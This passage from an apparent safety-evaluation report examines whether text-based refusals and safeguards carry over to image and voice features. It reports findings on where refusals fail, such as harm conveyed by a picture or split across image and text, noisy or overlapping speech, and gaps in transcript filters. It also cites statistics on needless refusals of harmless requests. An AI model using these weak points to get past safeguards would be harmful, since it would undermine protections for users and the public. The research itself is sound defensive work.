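The derivative would score 15 points lower on a knowledge test, so the developer could truthfully call it less capable. But it would solve almost twice as many problems for novices, because they describe problems badly and struggle to follow written instructions. Experts would do worse with it, because the model is weaker and the camera doesn't help them.

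OpenAI's High threshold in biology concerns help for novices, so a camera could bring a product closer to it without adding to the model's knowledge. One route to the Critical threshold is enabling an expert to develop a new threat, which depends much more on the model's knowledge and reasoning. A developer might therefore have good grounds to apply the parent model's "below Critical" verdict to a camera feature, but not a "below High" verdict.

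### Biology, cyberattack and AI research

A voice or camera could matter most in biology, because much of the work is physical and its results are often visible. The benefit would come mostly in the laboratory stages. Planning and literature searches work well in text, so a developer has less reason to expect either to change its results there. The evidence for an effect in the laboratory comes mainly from specialised systems doing harmless tasks, and general models still misread many images. This evidence makes premise 3 doubtful for a model close to the High threshold, but it doesn't show that a camera would take the model over it.

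Cyberattacks mainly involve code, commands and the responses of other software, all of which are hard to convey in speech. When OpenAI converted its written tests to audio for GPT-4o, it avoided or rewrote questions containing code or equations because they were awkward to speak. Someone who asks for an attack aloud could type the same request and probably get a better answer. Vision may help a model operate software that has only a graphical interface, but an attacker can usually copy text from a screen instead of photographing it. Voice could help deceive people over the telephone, but that depends on persuasion rather than hacking skill.

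A voice product can still be better at cyberattack than its parent if the developer also trains it to use tools. GPT-Realtime-2, for example, can call several tools at once during a conversation.

A new modality adds less to what a model can do in AI research than in the other risk areas. A model doing this work reads papers, writes code, runs experiments and examines the results, and nearly all of this material is available as text or numbers. Where a human researcher might look at a chart of a training run, the model can usually read the data behind it. Dictating instructions might save a researcher a little time, but that is far less help than the capable research engineer described in OpenAI's High threshold would provide. A verdict on AI research based on text testing should therefore hold for a plain voice or camera feature, unless the training that produced the feature also improved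 the model's reasoning or coding.

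## Whether refusals learned on text hold for images

Image input can weaken a model's safeguards even if it adds no new capability, because the model may answer a question about an image when it would refuse the same question in text. This matters for any model that a developer released only because of its safeguards, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6 in biology and cybersecurity. A developer that adds image input to such a model and inherits the safeguard verdict assumes that the model will also refuse harmful requests that arrive as images. This assumption, called refusal transfer, is premise 4 applied to images.

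### How an image enters the model

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Omni-Safety under Cross-Modality Conflict*, describe the usual design of a model that accepts several modalities. An image passes through three stages:

1. An encoder, a network that reads images, turns the picture into a series of vectors (lists of numbers) that represent what it shows.
2. A projector converts these vectors into the form that the language model uses for words.
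3. The language model places the converted vectors in one sequence with the user's typed words and processes everything together, layer by layer, before it answers.

Text and images share the last stage, so refusal training on text could in principle cover images at no extra cost. Whether it does depends on the internal state that a picture produces. At a given layer, let *h* be the model's average state for harmful written requests and *s* its average state for harmless ones. The difference *v* = *h* − *s* points from compliance towards refusal. For a new input with state *x*, Wang and colleagues measure the strength of the refusal signal as

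*p* = (*x* − *s*) · *v* / |*v*|²

A typical harmful written request has a *p* of 1, and a typical harmless one has a *p* of 0. If a picture with the same harmful meaning has a *p* well below 1, the model is more likely to answer it.

### Why refusals may fail on images

Images and text tend to occupy different regions of the model's internal space, so training on written requests may leave the image region largely unchanged. *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models* (2024) showed that adding even a blank image moved the model's internal state away from those produced by text alone. *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) found that images and text with the same meaning produced mismatched internal states in the layers that trigger refusal. Adding the matching text's internal states to the image's made the model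 considerably safer.

Later work suggests that models often detect the danger in a picture but don't refuse. In *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026) found that pictures moved the internal state of Gemma 3, an open model from Google, towards refusal whether or not they were harmful. The direction that separates harmful from harmless text therefore barely separated harmful from harmless pictures. It did separate them once the researchers subtracted the average state for plain coloured images.

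Wang and colleagues found a weaker refusal signal when a model had to combine text and an image to understand a request. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, *p* stayed above 0.9 in the later layers when one channel carried the whole request, but settled at about 0.7 when the meaning was split between the two. The vector from harmless to harmful requests pointed in roughly the same direction as the one for text, but was only 45 to 72 percent as long.

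Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, tested how much a model's refusals of images depend on the neurons behind its refusals of text. In each of ten open models, they found between 48 and 130 neurons that drive refusals of written requests. Disabling these neurons also reduced refusals of harmful images by 20 percentage points on average, even though the question beside each image was neutral. The same search found at most nine neurons per model that drive refusals of images. The pattern also held in models designed for several modalities from the start, as GPT-4o was.

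Larger models may not solve the problem. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) argues that models of any size will represent images and text differently because the two carry different information. But the paper does not study safety, and a developer could still train refusals directly on images.

A second explanation is that training a model to read images damages the refusals it already had. *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?* (2024) tested LLaMA-2 Chat 7B, an open model from Meta, before and after this training. Attacks on text benchmarks succeeded 10.4 percent of the time before and 54.4 percent afterwards, even though the training data was safe. On multimodal benchmarks the rate reached 96.2 percent. A developer that adds image input therefore needs to recheck refusals of text requests too.

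The same concern applies to fine-tuned features. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Gulati and Raval that narrow fine-tuning can sharply change the safety behaviour of a model that reads images. Tests with images revealed substantially more of the damage than text-only tests of the same model. A developer that tests a fine-tuned feature only with text could therefore miss much of the damage to its refusals.

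The third explanation is a shortage of safety training data with images. D'Incà and colleagues write that harmful examples with images are much harder to collect than written ones, so most models get little safety training on images and rely on what the underlying language model learned from text. This would also explain why the mismatch between image and text states goes uncorrected.

### Matched requests in text and in images

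Li and colleagues gave the ten models 472 harmful requests in several forms. The table below shows the percentage each model refused. In the last two columns, the accompanying question was neutral and only the image contained harmful content.

| Model | Written request | Written request plus harmful picture | Harmful picture only | Harmful words shown in an image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6 | 98.1 | 93.4 | 100.0 |
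| Qwen3.5-9B, thinking version | 98.5 | 97.5 | 50.8 | 93.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5 | 99.5 | 89.1 | 99.5 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.3 | 91.5 | 57.8 | 89.2 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 79.2 | 67.8 | 10.4 | 61.7 |
| Average of all ten models | 92.6 | 90.9 | 65.3 | 87.5 |

The models' average refusal rate was 27 percentage points lower when the harmful content was in a picture rather than in text. The share of harmful requests that get through matters more for a safeguard verdict, and it rose nearly fivefold, from 7.4 to 34.7 percent. The gap in refusal rates was only 5 points when the image contained words, probably because the models read the words and treated them much like typed text.

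The results for the two versions of Qwen3.5-9B are a reason not to inherit a safeguard verdict on the basis of text tests. Both versions refused almost the same share of written requests, but the thinking version's refusal rate on pictures was 43 percentage points lower than the other's.

The average gap between text and images may be overstated. Li and colleagues chose requests that models usually refuse in writing, which favours text in the comparison. A picture is also vaguer than a sentence, so a model might take it to show something harmless and give harmless advice, which would still count as a failure to refuse.

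Wang and colleagues avoided this vagueness by using written or spoken words instead of pictures of scenes. They converted 520 written requests into other modalities without changing their meaning, though they reworded requests that they split across channels. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B refused more than 90 percent of requests contained in a single channel, but only about 75 percent of those that combined text with an image or video. A second open model, MiniCPM-o-2.6, refused about 50 percent of the combined requests. These results suggest that a model can detect harm in either channel alone and still miss it when the meaning depends on both.

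Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, found that two leading commercial models gave harmful answers at nearly the same rate whether or not the prompts included images. Professional testers wrote 726 prompts, half of them text-only and half their multimodal equivalents, and people rated the harm in each answer. GPT-5 gave harmful answers to 27.4 percent of the prompts with images and 26.2 percent of the text-only prompts. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rates were about 19 and 20 percent. Mistral's Pixtral Large gave harmful answers more often to text-only prompts, at 60 percent compared with 50 percent for prompts with images.

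The relative safety of text and image prompts can change quickly, as the results for OpenAI's models show. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), which reports the first phase of the same project, found that GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 8 percent of prompts with images and 30 percent of text prompts. GPT-5 was therefore slightly safer than GPT-4o in text but much less safe with images. Ford and colleagues give different figures for GPT-4o in one passage, but the changes they report between the two models match the earlier table.

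Some models respond safely to harmful image prompts only because they misunderstand the image. *MSTS* (2025) tested the open model MiniCPM-2.6 on 400 prompts with images and on the same requests in text. Its answers were unsafe 7.3 percent of the time with images and 2.5 percent in text. Another 9.0 percent of its answers with images were safe only by accident, compared with 2.3 percent in text. If a later version understood all of those images and complied, its unsafe rate with images would be 16.3 percent. Improving a model's image understanding could therefore make it less safe even if its refusal training stays the same.

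### Benchmarks that state the harm in the text

Many benchmarks pair a harmful picture with a question that is harmful by itself. A model can refuse after reading only the question, so its score shows little about how it handles images. *VLSBench* (2024) calls this visual leakage. Hu, Liu and colleagues used an automated judge to label each item twice, first with the picture and then with the text alone. In four widely used benchmarks, less than 1 percent of the items were harmful only because of the picture.

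Li and colleagues tested ten models. The models refused 90.9 percent of requests on average when the text stated the harm shown in the picture, almost the same as for text alone. They refused 65.3 percent when the same pictures came with a neutral question. A developer that ran only the first test would have concluded that refusals transfer to images almost perfectly.

The objection also partly applies to Ford and colleagues' finding of near-parity. One of their three kinds of multimodal prompt paired a harmless picture with a harmful written request, so it mostly tested the response to text again.

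Hu and colleagues built a corrected benchmark of 2,241 image-question pairs in which the question looks harmless without the picture. GPT-4o answered safely, by refusing or warning the user, on only 21.4 percent of the pairs, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did so on 49.8 percent. Both models are now old. Some of the dangers are also subtle, such as children dropping a kitchen mixer, so a low score doesn't mean a model would help someone build a weapon. The benchmark covers weapons and cybercrime but has no category for biological threats. Still, the results show that high scores on benchmarks whose text leaks the danger can hide a serious weakness.

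### Training models to refuse harmful images

Leakage also made it harder to tell how to fix the problem. *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment* (2024) argued that text-only safety training was enough to protect models from harmful images, and that adding images to the training brought negligible benefit. Hu and colleagues found the same on benchmarks with leakage, but not on their own benchmark. The figures below show the percentage of answers from the open model Qwen2-VL-7B that were safe.

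| Training | SafeBench (leaking) | VLSBench (corrected) |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 87.2 | 13.8 |
| Text only | 98.8 | 67.4 |
| Text and images | 100.0 | 78.4 |

Text-only training brought most of the improvement even on the corrected benchmark, so refusals learned on text do transfer to images to some extent. For the older model LLaVA-1.5-7B, text-only training helped only about half as much as training with images, and neither worked well: the rate of safe answers rose from 6.6 percent to 14.0 percent with text and 21.3 percent with images. Training with images also lowered Qwen2-VL-7B's score on a general test of image understanding from 53.8 to 30.3, while text-only training lowered it to 46.5.

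D'Incà and colleagues developed MARS, a method that uses text-only safety data and doesn't retrain the model. MARS takes the refusal direction from written examples, removes the component common to all images, and pushes the model's internal state further towards refusal if it already leans that way. They compared it with SASA, an existing method that trains a classifier on multimodal data to decide when the model should refuse. They asked each model to describe harmful and harmless pictures, and the figures are the percentages it refused to describe.

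| Model | Harmful, untreated | Harmful, MARS | Harmless, MARS | Harmful, SASA | Harmless, SASA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 18.2 | 43.3 | 1.3 | 90.0 | 71.1 |
| Molmo2 | 0.2 | 68.1 | 7.3 | 64.2 | 15.2 |
| InternVL 3.5 | 11.2 | 70.4 | 10.3 | 60.2 | 4.9 |
| Qwen3-VL | 14.2 | 78.5 | 2.2 | 20.1 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3.5 | 22.9 | 51.1 | 0.6 | 65.1 | 13.7 |

MARS improved every model, which is further evidence that refusals learned on text can help with images. But even with MARS, the models described between 22 and 57 percent of the harmful pictures. MARS also lowered Qwen3.5's score on a test of university-level questions from 50.8 to 38.2 percent. Wang and colleagues used a similar approach with a refusal direction shared across modalities, and raised the average refusal rate of three models from 69.9 to 91.2 percent.

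### The cost in needless refusals

SASA made Gemma 3 refuse 71.1 percent of the harmless pictures, which is too many for most products. Models were refusing harmless requests even before these remedies. In *MOSSBench*, Li, Zhou and Zhou (2024) wrote 300 harmless requests with pictures that might look alarming, and found that models refused as many as 76 percent of them. On the same benchmark, *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that safety fine-tuning modestly raised needless refusals. Instructing Qwen3-VL to be safe made it refuse 40.3 percent of the harmless requests and did not reliably protect it from harmful ones.

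Some models become more cautious when a user attaches an image. Zhang and colleagues added a blank white picture to 100 harmless prompts on sensitive subjects. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 12 of the prompts as text alone and 63 with the picture, while GPT-4o mini's refusals rose from 12 to 46. On 100 harmful prompts, the blank picture reduced Claude's harmful answers from 18 to none. But on another set of prompts, it raised the open model Pixtral 12B's rate of harmful answers from 48 to 81 percent.

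A high refusal rate for images may mean only that the model tends to refuse prompts with attachments, whatever the attachments show. Developers can check for this when they compare text with images by also testing the text prompts with a blank image attached.

Zhang and colleagues also give a formula for weighing needless refusals against harmful answers. Let π be the share of requests that are harmful, *B* the increase in needless refusals and *H* the reduction in harmful answers, both in percentage points. The extra caution is worthwhile if one harmful answer is worse than *k* needless refusals, where

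*k* = ((1 − π) / π) × (*B* / *H*)

For Claude, *B* is 51 and *H* is 18. If one request in a hundred is harmful, *k* is about 280. Substantially helping someone make a biological weapon would be far worse than 280 needless refusals, but giving advice on shoplifting would not be. A developer therefore has good reason to accept many needless refusals of pictures related to dangerous biology, but not of pictures in general.

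### Filters on images

A filter that examines only the picture can miss harm that depends on the question. Hu and colleagues ran two widely used filters for explicit images on their benchmark, and neither flagged any of the pictures. These filters look for sexual content and similar material, so the result is weak evidence about how a filter built to recognise laboratory equipment would perform. But even a specialised filter could not determine from a photograph of a flask whether the user wants to make medicine or poison.

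The alternative is a filter that reads the picture and the question together. *OmniGuard* (2025) describes a separate model trained to do this for text, images, video and audio, and tests it on 15 benchmarks. A developer that adopts such a filter can't reuse the error rates measured for its text filter and has to measure the new filter's error rates.

Filters on the model's answers are easier to reuse. If a product accepts images but replies only in writing, the filter that checked the parent's replies can also check the derivative's, even when the derivative fails to refuse. However, an answer about a picture may not mention what the picture shows. For example, "Heat it for another ten minutes" looks harmless unless the filter also has access to the image showing what is in the flask.

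## Whether refusals learned on text hold for speech

A spoken request can contain the same words as a typed one, so refusals learned on text have a better chance of carrying over to speech than to pictures. The best result a developer has published is for GPT-4o. In August 2024, OpenAI converted its existing text safety tests into synthetic speech, played them to the model and graded a transcript of each spoken answer. GPT-4o avoided unsafe answers 95 percent of the time in text and 93 percent in audio. It avoided needless refusals 81 percent of the time in text and 82 percent in audio, so its audio safety score did not come from refusing more often. OpenAI concluded that its refusal training on text had carried over to audio.

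The same figures imply that unsafe answers rose from about 5 percent to about 7 percent, an increase of two-fifths. OpenAI did not give the number of prompts, so the difference may be due to chance.

OpenAI also reported anecdotal evidence that GPT-4o behaved less safely when the recording was poor, had background noise or an echo, or when someone interrupted the model while it was speaking, but it published no rates for these. It acknowledged that synthetic speech may not capture intonation, background noise or people talking over each other, so the 93 percent is best read as a result for clean speech.

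### GPT-Live and Advanced Voice Mode

OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) covers two newer voice models, GPT-Live-1 and the smaller GPT-Live-1 mini, which can listen and speak at the same time. OpenAI compared them with the latest versions of the models behind Advanced Voice Mode, the ChatGPT feature that let people talk to GPT-4o in 2024. It took some prompts from users who had agreed to share their voice conversations, and wrote others from its safety policies and converted them to speech. Each cell below gives the older model's safety score, then the new one's, where 1 is best.

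| Category | Real-user prompts, full model | Real-user prompts, mini | Synthetic prompts, full model | Synthetic prompts, mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 → 0.97 | 0.60 → 0.94 | 0.63 → 0.97 | 0.63 → 0.97 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 → 0.96 | 0.81 → 0.92 | 0.72 → 0.98 | 0.71 → 0.96 |
| Mental health | 0.90 → 0.90 | 0.78 → 0.84 | 0.57 → 0.84 | 0.47 → 0.81 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 → 0.82 | 0.78 → 0.78 | 0.72 → 0.91 | 0.72 → 0.89 |
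| Sexual content | 0.96 → 0.97 | 0.97 → 0.95 | 0.76 → 0.97 | 0.85 → 0.95 |
| Personal data | 0.96 → 0.96 | 0.95 → 0.95 | 0.90 → 0.97 | 0.79 → 0.97 |
| Hate | Not reported | Not reported | 0.87 → 1.00 | 0.82 → 0.98 |
| Gore | Not reported | Not reported | 0.61 → 0.97 | 0.80 → 0.96 |

On synthetic prompts about illicit behaviour, the full model's failure rate fell from 37 percent to 3 percent. OpenAI built the real-user set around cases in which Advanced Voice Mode was not giving ideal answers, and aimed the synthetic set at areas where it expected its existing models to be weak, so these rates don't measure how often the model fails in ordinary use.

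Choosing prompts in this way also favours the new model. Suppose two equally safe models each answer 10 percent of prompts badly, and their failures are unrelated. If a developer kept only the prompts that the old model had failed, the old model would score 0 and the new one about 0.90. OpenAI's selection was milder, since the older models still scored well in several categories. This bias is less likely to explain the gains on the synthetic prompts, because there OpenAI selected difficult subjects rather than individual failures. GPT-Live-1 is probably much safer than its predecessor on requests about illicit behaviour.

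Neither set compares voice with text, because OpenAI gave no scores for typed versions of the same prompts. The 0.63 for Advanced Voice Mode may therefore reflect hard prompts rather than any weakness in speech. A score of 0.97 does not prove that refusals transferred from text either, because OpenAI trained the GPT-Live models themselves to respond safely. The scores also include work that the voice models passed to other models, which apply their own refusals.

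For emotional reliance, the full model's score fell from 0.88 to 0.82 on real-user prompts but rose from 0.72 to 0.91 on synthetic ones. OpenAI says the fall is not statistically significant, but a developer with only the synthetic set would have reported a clear improvement. OpenAI attributes the difference to real conversations often being longer and more ambiguous, and to some users repeatedly trying to steer the model towards an unsafe answer. Prompts written from a safety policy tend to state the problem plainly.

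The difference may have little to do with sound. OpenAI writes that it transcribed the real-user recordings and then generated the model's response, but this doesn't make clear whether the models received the recordings or the transcripts. If they received transcripts, the real-user scores don't measure the effects of noise, accents or hesitation.

### The same requests in text and in speech

Independent researchers have made the comparison missing from the GPT-Live results. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VoxSafeBench*, gave models harmful requests in 20 categories as text, as clean synthetic speech, and as speech that varied in accent, age, emotion and background sound. The table shows the refusal rates of six of the models. The researchers had no text results for the audio version of GPT-4o.

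| Model | English text | English, clean speech | English, varied speech | Chinese text | Chinese, clean speech | Chinese, varied speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 82.5 | 92.1 | 92.3 | 90.5 | 93.5 | 91.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.3 | 92.2 | 91.5 | 89.1 | 88.1 | 84.7 |
| GPT-4o audio | – | 97.0 | 97.3 | – | 97.2 | 94.7 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 98.0 | 98.2 | 98.1 | 98.3 | 97.8 | 97.4 |
| Kimi-Audio | 99.4 | 98.5 | 98.2 | 97.9 | 96.3 | 95.8 |
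| MiMo-Audio | 93.3 | 94.3 | 93.9 | 93.3 | 92.4 | 91.7 |

Refusals learned on text carried over to speech far better than to pictures. The largest drop in refusal rate from text to clean speech was 1.6 points, for Kimi-Audio in Chinese, and Gemini 3 Pro refused English requests almost ten points more often in speech. One possible reason, which Wang and colleagues give for a related result, is that models write long, detailed answers to typed requests but default to short refusals for spoken ones.

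Refusal rates fell on prompts designed to get past refusals. In English, Gemini 3 Pro refused 24.3 percent of the typed single-message prompts and 29.4 percent of the spoken ones. Kimi-Audio's rate fell to 78.0 percent in text and 63.3 percent in speech. Similar scores in text and speech can therefore mean that both are similarly weak against determined users, and a safeguard verdict is mostly about those users.

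Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2026) got a less favourable result in *RedVox*, which used recordings of real people. They tested eight models in five European languages and found that the models were most vulnerable to spoken input. Depending on the model, between 10 and 44 percent of the answers to speech were unsafe or borderline. In most of the open models, even adding silence or background noise to a typed request increased the share of such answers, much as a blank picture changed some models' behaviour.

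The two benchmarks conflict less than they seem to. In *RedVox*, participants spoke a harmful statement and typed a short follow-up question, so the model had to combine speech and text to understand the request. Models that read images also refuse less often when a request's meaning is split across inputs. The typed versions used somewhat different wording, and nearly a third of the items concerned stereotypes, which drew many borderline answers. The *RedVox* results therefore probably overstate the effect of asking for something dangerous entirely by voice.

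*RedVox* also separates refusals from misunderstandings. OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2 was the safest model overall, with about 1 percent of its answers unsafe, but another 9.9 percent were harmless only because the model had misunderstood the request. As with misread images, better comprehension could make some of those answers unsafe. Wang and colleagues count an evasive answer without harmful content as a refusal, so misunderstandings may also explain some of the high scores in their table.

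Two smaller comparisons also had mixed results. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) tested assistants for wearable cameras by giving them the same question as text and as synthetic speech. All but one of the models understood the safety issue better in text, though the commercial models did only relatively little worse in speech. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) found that Microsoft's Phi-4 gave more toxic answers to audio than to text and that Qwen2 did the reverse, but both differences were small.

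### Languages, accents and noise

Most tests use synthetic speech because recordings of harmful requests are hard to get. Savoldi and colleagues recruited 52 volunteers from research institutions, and only half agreed to release their recordings publicly. In a survey afterwards, 61.5 percent were uncomfortable with releasing recordings of harmful content in their own voice.

Using a synthetic voice instead of a human one may matter little when the script is the same. Wang and colleagues had three adults re-record some of their synthetic items, and average scores changed by at most 3.2 points. That comparison covered reactions to emotion, background sounds and bystanders, not refusals of harmful requests. People reading a script also speak more fluently than people thinking aloud in a noisy room.

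*VoxSafeBench* modestly supports OpenAI's anecdotes about noise. It compares clean speech with recordings that mix accents, emotions and background sounds. In English, refusal rates differed by less than one percentage point. In Chinese, all eight model variants refused the varied speech less often, by 0.4 to 3.4 points. For GPT-4o audio, the share of Chinese requests that got through rose from 2.8 to 5.3 percent. Because the recordings vary in several ways at once, these results don't isolate the effect of noise.

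Real conditions could well be worse than those tested. Wang and colleagues added background sound to only 30 percent of the varied recordings, at 40 percent of the speaker's amplitude. They also discarded any clip in which speech-recognition software got more than 5 percent of the words wrong. This removed 9.2 percent of the clips in African English and 6.8 percent of those in Indian English, but no more than 5.3 percent for any variety of Chinese. They meant the filter to keep poor synthesis from spoiling the test, but it also removed speech that a model is more likely to mishear.

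Savoldi and colleagues used real voices and found that the difference between native and non-native English speakers was negligible or not statistically significant in five of the eight models. They contrast this with earlier work that reported strong accent effects using synthetic voices. The difference was largest in GPT-Realtime-2, which misunderstood non-native speakers more often and so gave them more answers that were safe only by accident. Only 18 people recorded the English requests, five of them native speakers, so the test could easily have missed a moderate effect.

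The language gap is larger. Across all models, 5.1 percent of answers in English were unsafe, compared with 10.0 percent in the other four languages. However, about three-quarters of the items in *RedVox* state the harmful request in writing and use audio only as a distraction. Most of the gap may therefore come from weaker refusals in those languages, whether the request is typed or spoken. Developers rarely publish results that would show whether this is the case. Savoldi and colleagues surveyed 38 speech models and found that only three came with safety tests in a language other than English.

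### What a transcript filter misses

For GPT-4o, OpenAI ran its existing text moderation model on transcripts of what the user and GPT-4o said, and blocked the output when the moderation model detected certain severe kinds of content. This reuses a parent's safeguards with little extra work, but a plain transcript records only the words, not how they were spoken.

Wang and colleagues tested whether models notice risks conveyed by the sound of a request rather than its words. They wrote requests that a text filter would have no reason to flag and changed only the sound, for example by having a child ask how to use a power drill, or someone with slurred speech ask for directions to drive home. Gemini 3 Pro acknowledged the problem in 39.5 percent of the requests in a child's voice and 76.1 percent of those in slurred speech. GPT-4o audio did so in none of the requests in a child's voice and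 2.7 percent of those in slurred speech.

When the researchers added the missing fact in writing, such as "The speaker is a child", the safest of three text models acknowledged it in 92.5 percent of the child-voice items and all of the slurred-speech items. A developer could therefore recover some of what a transcript loses by having a separate detector label the speaker and the background. The labels would be imperfect, since Gemini 3 Pro recognised a child's voice only 83.1 percent of the time when asked directly.

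When two people talk at once, a transcript may leave out one speaker or merge their sentences. The models tested in *VoxSafeBench* answered overlapping speech unsafely in 4.7 to 15.2 percent of cases. For each model, at least 46.8 percent of those unsafe answers involved a request that it handled safely when it heard the request alone.

Transcription errors create another gap. If the transcription software turns the name of a pathogen into an ordinary word, the filter receives nonsense, while the voice model, which processes the audio directly, may still recognize the name.

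A live conversation also leaves no time to hold back an answer until a filter has examined all of it, as a developer can with written answers. If the model speaks 150 words a minute, the user hears ten words before a filter that takes four seconds can react. For GPT-Live, OpenAI checks inputs and outputs during the conversation, and the system can steer or interrupt an answer, play a safety message or end the call. OpenAI says these protections are "designed to be on par" with those for its text models, but it publishes no detection rates for them.

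### Biology and cyberattack

None of the voice safety tables has a row for biology or cyberattacks. OpenAI does not explain what its "illicit behaviour" category includes. *VoxSafeBench* covers cybercrime and conventional weapons but not biological weapons. It also combines all 20 of its categories into one refusal rate. The safety requests in *RedVox* concern crime, guns, drugs, sexual content and self-harm.

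Good results in these categories are still useful because they show that a model can recognise a dangerous spoken request and apply its refusal training. A voice product that failed at this would be unlikely to protect against requests about pathogens. Passing is much weaker evidence than failing, because refusal training can carry over to speech for one kind of request and not for another.

Gemini 3 Pro, for example, refused harmful requests more often in speech than in text, but was far worse in speech at protecting secrets such as passwords and account numbers. When users asked it to repeat, format, check or save such details, it disclosed them in 23.9 percent of typed requests, 77.7 percent of requests in clean speech and 81.2 percent in varied speech. The test is strict, since some of these requests could be innocent, but the wording was the same in text and speech. A developer that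 had checked only ordinary harmful requests would have concluded that the model was safer by voice.

The danger in a biology request is also less obvious than in most everyday test prompts. A request for help buying an unregistered gun is plainly dangerous, but a question about growing a virus may come from a student, and the right answer often depends on technical details that are easy to mishear. Tone probably matters less here than it does for self-harm, because the danger of a laboratory protocol lies in its words and numbers. A transcript filter could therefore work rather well for biology if the technical terms are transcribed correctly. The risk from speech is smaller for cyberattacks, since code and commands are awkward to speak.

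The failure rate a developer can accept differs too. If each hard request had an independent 3 percent chance of an unsafe answer, as GPT-Live-1's score for illicit behaviour might suggest, about 23 attempts would give someone an even chance of getting at least one. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI also uses automated biology monitors that can end a call and penalises repeated abuse. OpenAI judged that neither GPT-Live model could plausibly be High without help from other models, so these protections matter most when a caller's request reaches a more capable model.

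## Whether text persuasion scores apply to real-time voice

In August 2024, OpenAI rated GPT-4o Medium for persuasion in text and Low in voice. The two studies behind the ratings had different designs, and later research has mostly tested typed chat, so there is little evidence that a persuasion score from typed conversations is a safe upper limit for a voice product.

### Persuasion, manipulation and emotional reliance

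Persuasion is changing what someone believes or does by communicating with them, including by giving them true and relevant reasons. Manipulation gets around a person's reasoning, for example through guilt or false urgency. A chatbot that raises money by explaining what a donation buys is persuading without manipulating. Emotional reliance means a user depends on a model for company or support, perhaps at the expense of relationships with other people. A lonely user may rely on a voice assistant in this way even if it never tries to change their mind.

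OpenAI's 2023 framework had risk levels for persuasion. Google DeepMind's framework instead has a Critical Capability Level for harmful manipulation. A model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and severe harm could reasonably result. The framework covers harm from what people then believe or do, but not the separate harm of bypassing their reasoning. The level is therefore close to a threshold for persuasion that causes severe harm, although it is named for manipulation.

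Neither company set a severe-risk threshold for emotional reliance, which OpenAI scores in its ordinary safety tests. Reliance could still make persuasion easier, because people may trust a voice they feel attached to. During early testing of GPT-4o, OpenAI noticed users saying things like "This is our last day together." It said these cases seemed benign but were worth studying over longer periods.

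### GPT-4o's two persuasion studies

In the text study, OpenAI tested whether articles and chatbots generated by GPT-4o changed people's opinions on selected political topics more than articles by professional writers did. The AI content was no more persuasive overall, but it was more persuasive in three of twelve cases. OpenAI rated GPT-4o's text persuasion risk as marginally Medium, using thresholds it had registered in advance.

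The voice study had over 3,800 participants in US states with safe Senate races. OpenAI measured how far audio clips and spoken conversations shifted their hypothetical party preferences, and compared GPT-4o's effect with that of humans. GPT-4o's clips had 78 percent of the human clips' effect, and its conversations had 65 percent of the human conversations' effect. OpenAI rated the persuasion risk from voice as Low.

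| | Text study | Voice study |
|---|---|---|
| AI content | Articles and chatbots | Audio clips and spoken conversations |
| Human comparison | Professional articles | Human clips and human conversations |
| Outcome | Opinions on selected political topics | Hypothetical party preference |
| Result | No better overall; ahead in 3 of 12 cases | 78% of the human effect for clips, 65% for conversations |
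| Rating | Medium, marginally | Low |

OpenAI estimated that after one week the effect of the AI conversations was 0.8 percent and that of the AI clips was −0.72 percent. It did not publish the immediate effects in the same units or any follow-up figures for the human persuaders, so readers cannot calculate how much of the effect faded or tell whether human persuasion lasted longer. After the follow-up survey, OpenAI played participants clips supporting the opposite side to limit any lasting influence.

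The ratings don't show that GPT-4o is less persuasive by voice than in text. Party preference is probably harder to change than an opinion on a single issue. Dividing the AI's effect by the human effect partly corrects for this, since the human speakers faced the same difficulty, but the result then depends on which humans the AI is compared with. GPT-4o's text chatbots, which could answer a reader's objections, were compared with professional articles, which could not, while its voice conversations were compared with live human conversations.

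This difference could be large enough to explain the lower rating. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that typed conversations were more persuasive than a single written message, by 41 percent for GPT-4o and 52 percent for GPT-4.5. If human conversation has the same advantage over a fixed human message, an AI conversation with 65 percent of the human conversation's effect would have about 92 percent of the fixed message's effect (0.65 × 1.41), or about 99 percent with the GPT-4.5 figure. GPT-4o's voice would then look much like its text, which was no more persuasive than the professional articles. This calculation applies figures from typed AI conversations to human speech, so it cannot estimate the true effect of voice.

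The Low voice rating also did not affect GPT-4o's release. Under the 2023 rules, a model's overall rating was its highest rating in any category, so the text result alone made GPT-4o Medium, a level at which OpenAI could release a model.

### Why voice might persuade more, or less

A voice can convey emotion that the same words lack in text. Outside testers got GPT-4o to repeat false information and produce conspiracy theories aloud. They told OpenAI they were concerned that these might be more persuasive in speech, especially if the model spoke emotively. OpenAI also warned that a human-like voice could lead people to trust a model more than they should.

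The pace of a voice conversation could also make a model more persuasive. GPT-4o took an average of 320 milliseconds to respond to speech, about as long as a person does in conversation. Someone on a call feels pressure to reply, so they have less time than someone reading a chat message to think of an objection or look up a claim. But a listener can interrupt a weak argument before the model has finished it.

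Real-time voice may be less persuasive than text, mainly because speech is slower. A model can display several paragraphs at once but needs minutes to say them. The listener also can't go back to a figure or an earlier step in the argument. This may make a complicated case less convincing, though it also makes errors harder to spot.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

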